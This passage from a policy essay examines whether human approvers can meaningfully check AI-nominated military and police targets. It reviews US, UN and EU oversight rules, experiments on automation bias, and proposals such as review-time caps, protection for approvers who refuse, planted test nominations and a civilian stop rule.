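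A presumption that made sense for orders would be a poor rule for machine nominations, which can be wrong far more often. If 1,000 of 10,000 nominations are wrong, approvers with the same judgement would correctly refuse 900 and wrongly refuse 90. Real approvers would probably do worse. With the 35% catch rate and 6% false refusal rate from Skitka's cockpit experiment, they would correctly refuse 350 and wrongly refuse 540. Even then, a wrong refusal usually loses one target, which staff can check and nominate again, while a wrong approval may kill a family.

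German soldiers have a broader right to refuse. They need not obey orders that violate human dignity or serve no official purpose, and they must not obey orders to commit a crime. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff refused to keep working on military software because he feared that it would support the invasion of Iraq. A military court demoted him, but the Federal Administrative Court cleared him in 2005 on grounds of conscience. German forces continued to operate, including in Afghanistan, which counts against the claim that such rights make an army unworkable. However, few German soldiers have tested these rights in heavy fighting.

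Armed forces could protect an approver who refuses an individual target nomination without giving every soldier a right to debate orders. The commander could still ask someone else to review the target, so one stubborn or partisan officer could not block a lawful campaign. But a commander determined to carry out an unlawful strike could also keep asking until somebody agreed, so this limited right would do much more to catch errors than to support principled refusal.

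## What human-oversight rules require

Most rules on human oversight require a person to take part in the decision, but few require that person to be able to refuse. The clearest power to overrule a machine is in European civilian law, which exempts the armed forces. The military texts call for human judgement without specifying how much evidence or time a person needs to exercise it, and they do not protect an approver whom a superior punishes for refusing.

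### The Pentagon's directive

The main U.S. rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon can meet this standard by giving a person the opportunity to judge, even if that person lacks enough evidence to do so.

The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government white paper that calls it "a flexible term" because no single level of judgement suits every situation. The white paper adds that human judgement means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. That makes sense for a ship's missile defences, which may have to fire faster than anyone can approve each shot. But a commander who approved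 a list of 1,000 targets in one sitting could also claim to have exercised an appropriate level of judgement.

Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had copied the phrase from its 2012 directive and missed a chance to make it clearer. Britain similarly requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

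The directive probably doesn't cover Maven. It excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and Maven recommends targets but doesn't fire weapons. The directive does cover a semi-autonomous missile that a commander launches at one of those targets. Anyone who authorises the use of such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, according to a Pentagon summary. But the directive's testing requirements don't extend to the software that recommended the target.

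At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst worried that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive was not written for. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have replaced the 2023 version since then.

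Congress may put the directive's main phrase into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the bill became law, the Pentagon could no longer drop the requirement on its own, but approvers would still not know what it entitles them to.

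At another hearing, on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions. They were concerned that targeting could outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A statute that only required a person to approve each strike would not address this concern. People reviewed the Minab school's entry on the target list several times without removing it.

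### Anthropic and fully autonomous weapons

The best-known dispute of 2026 over military AI was about whether weapons need a human approver at all. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon said a company's policies should not restrict lawful uses, and in March it designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which restricted the use of Claude in military contracts.

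Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in February that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person involved. He did not object to partly autonomous weapons, and he accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. A Pentagon spokesman said the department also did not want weapons that operated without human involvement. The two sides therefore disagreed less about whether a person should approve attacks than about whether a supplier could require that approval as a condition of using its software.

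Neither side's position addressed the quality of the approval. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's condition in full, officers could still have used Claude to help prepare target lists and approved each entry in 20 seconds.

A supplier that enforced its conditions would add a veto outside the chain of command. The Pentagon has made such a veto easier to avoid by signing agreements with eight other companies for its classified networks. It can turn to another supplier, much as a commander can keep looking for an officer who will approve a strike. Google's contract reportedly includes language against using its AI in autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human supervision and control, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. This arrangement can be defended on democratic grounds, since voters can remove a government but not a company's board, but it leaves the restriction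 largely dependent on how the Pentagon interprets it.

### The 2023 declaration and the UN talks

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Kahn and colleagues quote its clause on training, which says states should teach people who "use or approve the use of" military AI enough about a system's capabilities and limits to make informed judgements and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

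Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, but it is not legally binding. Training is also an uncertain remedy. The physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse with flawed advice despite a 20-hour course on AI, and in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment people with a little knowledge of AI deferred to it most. Even trained approvers may not be given enough time to apply what they learned.

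Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. They have not begun negotiating a treaty, but on 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on possible elements of an agreement. The group described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

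The word "capable" matters because, as the group's chair said in a United Nations meeting, the description depends on what a system can do, not on its designers' purpose. A drone that can complete an attack alone would fall under the description even if its operator's orders required approval for each shot. But Maven combined with an ordinary missile that needs a launch order would not, even if a person gave the order carelessly.

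The chair also drew much the same line as the Pentagon does for semi-autonomous weapons. A system falls outside the description if a person has chosen the specific group of targets, but not if the person has only named a class of targets, so one human decision can cover many targets.

The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the wording could cover more than governments intended. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together", which might include sensors and analytical software in a network that feeds an autonomous weapon. If so, governments might have to give that software the legal review required for new weapons. The rules could then apply to decision-support software when it feeds an autonomous weapon, but not when it feeds a hurried human approver.

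An earlier draft by the GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Among other measures, states were to have a human assess legal obligations, make sure people could deactivate weapons in time, and reduce automation bias as far as possible. The draft did not specify how long the assessment should take or what evidence it should use.

At a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair said the final text still requires control and human judgement. Austria complained there that a few delegations had forced late changes and that the text had lost important paragraphs. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. Turkey had already recorded its view that the references to control and judgement set no new legal standard and don't require constant human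 control. If other governments share Turkey's reading, the text gives an approver nothing beyond what existing law provides.

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. But the review conference ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

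For now, the existing duty to verify targets helps an approver more than any of these texts. Völkerrechtsblog cites a report for the Yugoslavia tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, which concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence about targets. This requirement covers the information behind an approval, whether or not software nominated the target.

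### The power to override in European law

The European Union's AI Act sets more specific requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in policing and migration. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and "disregard, override or reverse the output". Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. ICE reportedly allows officers to ignore a birth certificate that contradicts the face-recognition app. A rule like that would be hard to reconcile with these duties.

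The act adds a check for systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The word "separately" matters because Skitka's two-person crews did no better than people working alone. Even separate checks of the same blurred photograph may share a mistake, though. Another provision bars police who search recorded footage from making a decision that harms someone legally based on the match alone. That is closer to what Christopher Gatlin needed, since his case lacked sound independent evidence.

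Governments can avoid the two-person rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match is most likely to lead to detention in these fields. The act also doesn't apply at all to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an EU country's army could use a system like Lavender without meeting Article 14.

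The high-risk rules have not started to apply. They were due in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and migration.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. European data protection regulators say in their guidance that an organisation cannot escape this rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. They say human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

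Courts have applied a similar test. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber over drivers whose accounts it had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications they had. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, a score that human approvers nearly always follow would still count as an automated decision.

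The GDPR does not govern police investigations or national defence. A separate EU directive restricts fully automated decisions by police, but allows them if national law provides safeguards, including a right to human intervention. Suspects usually use that right after the decision, when they may already be in custody, and people on a target list have no equivalent right.

### Whether a weak check is better than none

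Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 policies require of people with the research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide this oversight. They struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and neither explanations nor warnings reliably help.

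Green's second argument is political. Officials who believe that a person will catch the errors may adopt software they would otherwise reject as too inaccurate or unjust. The oversight requirement gives a flawed system legitimacy and lets the agency and the vendor blame the person overseeing it when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before deployment.

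Even a poor check stops some mistakes. When employees took part in Michigan's fraud findings, the findings were wrong about half as often as when MiDAS made them alone, although the cases may have differed. An approver who caught errors as often as Skitka's students did would stop 35 of every 100 wrong nominations, and that could spare some families.

Both arguments can be right, depending on how much the check increases the use of the software. Suppose an army would trust a system with only 600 nominations if no human approved them. At an error rate of 10%, it would attack 60 wrong targets. If the presence of an approver persuades the army to use the system for 1,000 nominations, the approver stops 35 of the 100 wrong ones and the army attacks 65. In general, a check with catch rate h increases the number of wrong attacks if it makes the use of the system grow by a factor of more than

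1 / (1 − h)

For a catch rate of 35%, this is about 1.54. The army in the example would also hit more valid targets, so it might reasonably consider the arrangement a success, even though civilians near its targets would be slightly worse off. The check does more harm if the army also relaxes earlier review because an approver comes later. Israel's army cut its requirement for supporting intelligence, although there is no evidence that it did so because of the final approval.

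Green's evidence is mainly about whether people can judge an algorithm's advice, and less about whether they would refuse an order on principle. An officer who is bad at spotting a misidentified truck may still recognise that an order to arrest the opposition is wrong. This is a reason to keep a person involved even when software makes fewer mistakes than people do, but only if that person can refuse without being ruined for it. Green's demand for evidence before deployment is also harder to meet in war, because armed forces would have to show the public how well their approvers perform without revealing how they choose targets.

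Fudan University's analysis argues that human judgement matters only when operators have adequate information, enough time, a genuine veto and traceable records. The table compares the rules on these four points and on whether they protect a person who refuses. None of the rules sets a minimum review time or requires measuring how many wrong nominations approvers catch.

| Rule | Information | Time | Power to stop | Protection for refusing | Proof of compliance |
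|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive 3000.09 | Clear displays and training | No minimum | Weapon must allow human judgement and deactivation | None | Weapon tests and, for some systems, senior review |
| Political Declaration (not binding) | Training on a system's limits | No minimum | Safeguards such as switching off a system that misbehaves | None | Nothing enforceable |
| UN draft of December 2025 (since changed) | Clear displays and training | No minimum | Timely deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism | None | Tests, legal reviews and investigation of incidents |
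| EU AI Act (from December 2027, not military) | Overseer must be able to interpret the output | No minimum | Overseer can override the output or stop the system | Covers reporting a breach, not refusing | Logs and an assessment before the system goes on sale |
| GDPR, Article 22 (not police or military) | Reviewer should consider all relevant data | No minimum | Reviewer must have authority to change the decision | None | Organisation should record what the human does |

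## How to make a refusal possible and test it

An armed force or police agency can go beyond these rules by showing approvers the evidence behind each nomination, limiting how many they handle in an hour, and protecting them when they refuse. It can then measure whether they refuse the right nominations. Researchers have tried some of these steps in laboratories and airports, but there is little public evidence from targeting cells.

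### Showing the evidence behind a nomination

The simplest improvement is to show the approver what other people in the organisation know. For a building, that means the date of the latest photograph, the source and age of the label, and any objection an analyst has raised. At Minab, the approver could then have seen the 2019 note about changes to the compound, if someone had connected the analyst's tool to the target database.

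The file should also show which claims came from software. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from.

Approvers need to see a system's track record beside its confidence scores. Military Times reports that in 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting AI was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90%. An approver who saw only the score would have had little reason to check a nominated target, but seeing the track record too would have given them a very good reason.

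Most approvers will learn to ignore warnings about old data if most files carry one. If 800 of 1,000 files have old photographs, for example, sending them all back will halt the campaign. Commanders can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what a warning requires, such as a new photograph before any strike on a building last photographed more than a year ago.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

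A recommendation can change how much evidence people think they need. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes this effect in analysts who see a suggested match before judging the evidence themselves. To avoid it, the software could show the photograph and sources, ask the approver what they see, and only then reveal its label.

Psychologists call a step that interrupts quick acceptance a cognitive forcing function. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. In medicine, a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one.

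*To Trust or to Think* (2021), the main experiment, analysed answers from 199 people who were shown photographs of meals and asked to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

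| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: picked the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| AI wrong: followed its suggestion | 64% | 48% | – |
| All questions: picked the right ingredient | 56% | 57% | 42% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised correct answers by 0.66 standard deviations and reduced agreement with the AI by 0.36. The second effect matters more here because an approver only has to reject a bad nomination, not find the right answer. It amounts to catching 52% of the AI's errors instead of 36%.

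Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, the totals imply that people did slightly worse on those questions with forcing, getting about 67% correct, compared with 72% without it. That is probably a good trade for air strikes, but a commander would lose some valid targets.

Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so approvers' preferences are a poor guide to which interface protects civilians best. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting.

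The benefit may not carry over to harder judgements. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants who least enjoyed effortful thinking. Approving a suspected militant as a target is more like judging from a file whether a patient is dangerous than like choosing ingredients. Approvers could also type a careless guess just to see the recommendation, and they can't form a judgement of their own if the file holds only coordinates and a label.

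Another option is to withhold the software's advice when the software is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm that bad advice did to clinicians' decisions but led them to miss more conditions that patients had. Approvers could likewise overlook a hospital near a target if they took missing advice as a sign that nothing was wrong.

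### Limiting the pace

A cap on approvals per person per hour stops commanders from handling a surge in nominations by shortening each review. If a review takes half an hour, the cap is two an hour. A second rule should make silence count as refusal, so a nomination lapses unless somebody approves it.

Suppose 1,000 nominations arrive in a day and ten approvers, each working 12 hours, can review 240 of them. Without approval, the other 760 lapse, and the commander must find more approvers or decide which targets matter most. If strikes went ahead unless someone objected, those 760 targets would be attacked without review.

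Extra time helps only if people have a use for it. Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that a forced delay can prevent hasty responses in easy visual searches, but longer search times alone did not reduce misses in a difficult one. A targeting cell should therefore tell approvers how to use the half-hour, for instance by comparing an old photograph with a new one and searching for the address online.

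Commanders can evade a cap on approvals by bundling 50 targets into one approval, so the cap must count targets rather than signatures. They can also fill the extra approver posts with people who can't read the evidence, or resubmit a lapsed nomination until a tired approver accepts it. Logging every resubmission would expose the last tactic.

These limits suit planned strikes on fixed sites and most arrests, but not the defence of a ship under missile attack, where treating silence as refusal could kill the crew. A commander could abuse an exception for emergencies, so the rules should confine it to attacks already under way and require a review afterwards.

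### Protecting the person who refuses

Refusing should take no more work than approving. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment on checking AI suggestions, people accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect. The Home Office creates the same kind of burden by requiring caseworkers to explain rejections but not acceptances. An agency that wants reasons could ask for one sentence for either decision and have someone else do any further investigation.

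Approvers also need to know that an honest mistake will not harm their careers. A refusal is in good faith if the approver believes the reason they give, even if it turns out to be wrong. Commanders should not punish good-faith refusals or set quotas for approvals. A quota for refusals would be no better, because approvers could meet it by rejecting sound nominations at random.

Commanders can informally penalise people who refuse even when formal punishment is banned, so an office outside the strike command could receive a copy of every refusal and track what happens to the person who made it. The office should also be able to delay a strike while it investigates a serious objection. If a commander sends the nomination to another approver, that person should judge it without knowing about the refusal, and the office should see both decisions. The office can still fail if it is understaffed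 or if commanders shut it out, as reportedly happened to the Pentagon's civilian-harm centre.

There is less evidence for these protections than there is on interfaces. The closest experiment is the trial in which medical students spoke up far more often when the surgeon had encouraged them. Nobody seems to have tested whether protection from a commander makes people more willing to refuse a strike.

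### A pause after grave harm

A single approver can't easily stop a campaign to check whether an error that killed civilians is about to kill more. Brian Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule" in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the targeting system in comparable missions and trigger an independent review of the data and approvals. The government would then have to explain publicly what part the system played.

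Hudson borrows the idea from software engineering, where some companies stop releasing new features once a service has failed more often than an agreed limit allows. He also notes that the Red Cross has recommended retesting or suspending military AI systems when there are concerns about their reliability or lawfulness. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend Pentagon AI policy to systems that influence targeting, but would not require an automatic pause.

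*AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that American forces made 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days of the war with Iran. That means about 4,500 came after the day of the Minab strike. A stop rule could have held back strikes on fixed sites with old files while allowing those based on recent evidence. Its effect would have depended on the definition of a "comparable mission". The rule would have stopped almost nothing if the term covered only schools, and most of the air campaign if it covered every target Maven had handled.

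A pause could also reward an enemy who hides weapons near civilians or fabricates reports of deaths. Hudson's requirement for credible evidence helps guard against fabrication, but someone still has to judge credibility quickly. If the strike command makes that judgement, it has a reason to find the evidence insufficient.

### Planting bad nominations

Airports test whether screeners notice rare dangers by adding a stored picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. This is called threat image projection. If the screener reports the picture, the machine immediately shows that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners typically detect 80 to 90% of these images. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before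 they return to work.

A targeting cell could plant nominations with known flaws in the same way. It might copy an old file on a building that has since become a school, or attach a militant's name to a phone that his brother now uses. The cell would have to make sure an approved fake could never reach a weapon. It should also avoid teaching approvers that any strange target is probably a test that someone else will stop.

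Planted cases may improve performance as well as measure it. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched screens of letters for rare targets. When the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a target and gave feedback on them, detection in the real trials rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms.

In another experiment, the students searched for two letters, but the planted trials contained only one, and they became no better at finding the other. A cell that plants only misidentified trucks may therefore not help its approvers notice converted schools.

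Chen and Howe found a less encouraging result. In one group, pairs of people checked the same images. In the other, individuals had half as many images to check but also received simulated tumours planted by the researchers. Planting raised both detections and false alarms, but didn't convincingly improve people's ability to tell images with tumours from those without. The comparison group had a second reader, so the result doesn't show that planting is useless. The study was also small, with only seven pairs of initial readers.

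Even a change in approvers' willingness to refuse could be valuable. Suppose 1% of real nominations are wrong. Adding ten bad ones to every 100 would raise the share of bad nominations an approver sees to 10%. As in the earlier calculation, an approver with a d′ of 2 who adjusted fully to that share would catch 46% of bad nominations instead of 10%. Their false refusal rate would rise from 0.05% to 1.8%. Too much emphasis on misses could make approvers refuse too often. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people report too many tumours.

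### Who should run the tests

The results are less useful if screeners can recognise the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate images from their own airport, and 34% of the images looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun placed where no terrorist would put it. An airport's high detection rate may therefore partly reflect easy tests.

Organisations may also test themselves too gently. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, tested its screeners by having local staff carry prohibited items through checkpoints. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports. At most of these airports, screeners did worse in the contractor's tests than in the local ones, according to Grover's testimony, *Aviation Security* (2016). Nearly 14% of airports filed no threat-image results at all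 in the 2013 fiscal year.

These findings are a strong reason to have someone outside the strike command design the planted nominations and keep the results. The tester also needs the power to get problems fixed. Defense Daily reports that by September 2018, the TSA had formally resolved none of the nine security vulnerabilities its inspectors had reported from covert tests since 2015.

### How much a test can prove

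Thirty planted nominations are enough to expose a rubber stamp. If an approver's catch rate is h, the chance of missing all of n bad nominations is

(1 − h)ⁿ

If an approver rejects none of 30 planted errors, their catch rate is below about 10%, with 95% confidence, because an approver with a 10% catch rate would miss all 30 only about 4% of the time. This assumes that the planted errors resemble real ones and that the approver judges each one separately.

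Thirty cases are much less informative about an approver whose catch rate is near the middle. If the approver rejects 15 of the 30, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 69%. Even a perfect score shows only that the rate is above about 90%.

The test must also include nominations that an independent team has confirmed are sound, because an approver who refuses everything will catch all 30 bad ones. To show a false refusal rate below 5%, an approver must review 59 sound nominations and refuse none. Such a record could protect a careful approver whom a commander accuses of obstruction.

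An approver who spends half an hour on each nomination sees 16 in an eight-hour shift. If 5% of nominations are bad ones planted as a test, the approver will have to review 600 nominations, over about 38 shifts, to see 30 planted ones. A cell could get results sooner by pooling them across approvers, but a good average could hide one person who approves everything.

### Adding more approvers

Several approvers can catch more errors than one if they judge independently and any of them can stop the strike. If three such approvers each catch 50% of bad nominations, 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) get through. But if all three trust the same faulty screen, the second and third may miss exactly what the first missed, in which case 50% still get through. The table assumes that each approver refuses 5% of sound nominations.

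| Arrangement | Bad nominations passed | Sound nominations refused |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 50% | 5% |
| Three independent, any one can refuse | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| Three independent, majority decides | 50% | 0.7% |
| Three who always judge alike | 50% | 5% |

If independent approvers each catch half of the bad nominations, a majority vote among them also catches only half, though it protects sound nominations from mistaken rejection. A government that wants to prevent wrongful strikes should therefore let any one approver stop the process, at least until someone has checked the objection.

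Experiments suggest that approvers at the same screen may not judge independently. Skitka's two-person crews did no better than individuals, and Chen and Howe cite research in which two searchers tended to miss the same things. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the evidence on second readers mixed. Approvers would be more likely to judge independently if one examined a new satellite image, another searched public sources, a third read the reports behind the label, and none saw the others' answers first.

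### What Central Command changed after Minab

US Central Command has adopted some of these ideas since the school strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, summarising a Bloomberg report from September 2026, describes dozens of changes that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

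These changes directly address the failure at Minab, but Maven still can't correct the official intelligence databases. If a flag stops one strike and nobody updates the database entry, the next planner will see the same wrong label.

Whether this second check strengthens the approver depends on what people do when it finds nothing. Suppose an approver catches 50% of bad nominations without help. With automatic flags, they catch 90% of the errors the software flags but only 10% of the others, because they have stopped looking as hard. If the software flags a share s of all errors, the new catch rate is

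0.9 × s + 0.1 × (1 − s)

If the software flags 80% of errors, the catch rate rises to 74%. If it flags 30%, the rate falls to 34%, and the approver would have done better alone. In this example, the flags help only if the software flags more than half of the errors. The risk is worth taking seriously because students in Skitka's study missed far more events when a usually helpful aid gave no prompt.

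A second program can find errors the first could not if it compares the entry with maps, new photographs or a school's website, but it will add little if it reads the same outdated entry. Someone then has to investigate what it flags, and Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk to one person. The public reports don't disclose how many flags there are, whether the final approver sees them, or how often one has stopped a strike.

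### The costs of delay and mistaken refusals

Commanders can reasonably object that all this checking will lose battles. Harding quotes Admiral Cooper's argument that AI lets leaders "make the right decisions faster than the enemy". A mobile missile launcher may disappear or fire while an approver compares photographs, and the deaths it causes matter as much as those from a mistaken strike.

That argument justifies less checking for launchers, but not for buildings that have stood in the same place for decades. Speed also doesn't guarantee success. Steven Feldstein, the former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces. This weakens the claim that every delay prevents a victory, though it doesn't show that a slower campaign would have worked better.

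Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that good oversight can be a strategic advantage. A lawful strike can still anger an ally or lose the cooperation of local people who supply intelligence. Summers concedes that Western armed forces can't keep their current form of oversight at machine speed, and wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements should stay human.

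A second objection is that people often refuse when they should have approved. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that an AI was 85% accurate. The experimenter made some of them more concerned about their image, and this group followed the AI's advice less often. The answers they gave instead were right only about 25% of the time. An approver might similarly refuse a sound nomination to look independent. This is a good reason to measure false refusals and to treat a refusal as the start of a second check, not as proof that the target is wrong.

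### Testing refusal on principle

A perfect score on planted mistakes predicts little about whether an approver would refuse an order that is wrong even though the facts are right, such as an order to help arrest the opposition. An approver who rejects a school planted as a fake target is doing what the organisation wants and will probably be praised, but one who refuses to help with the arrests is defying the people who run it.

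An exercise could test refusal more realistically by having a commander order a strike that would clearly kill too many civilians. Hofling's hospital experiment used a similar deception. But officers who know that such exercises exist may guess that refusal is the right answer, and repeated deception could make them mistake a real unlawful order for a test. A government that intends to give unlawful orders would also have little reason to run the exercise honestly.

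It may help to have different people answer different questions. Summers describes British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it should happen. This gives someone a duty to object to a strike that should not happen, even when the target is correct and the lawyer has approved it. But the policy adviser mainly considers political and strategic consequences, and could recommend a cruel strike because it would be useful.

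After a real refusal, an outside office can also check whether the strike went ahead, who approved it instead, and whether the person who refused kept their post and was still promoted. If the records contain no refusals on principle, the office would need confidential interviews to learn whether approvers had never faced a wrongful order or had been afraid to refuse one.
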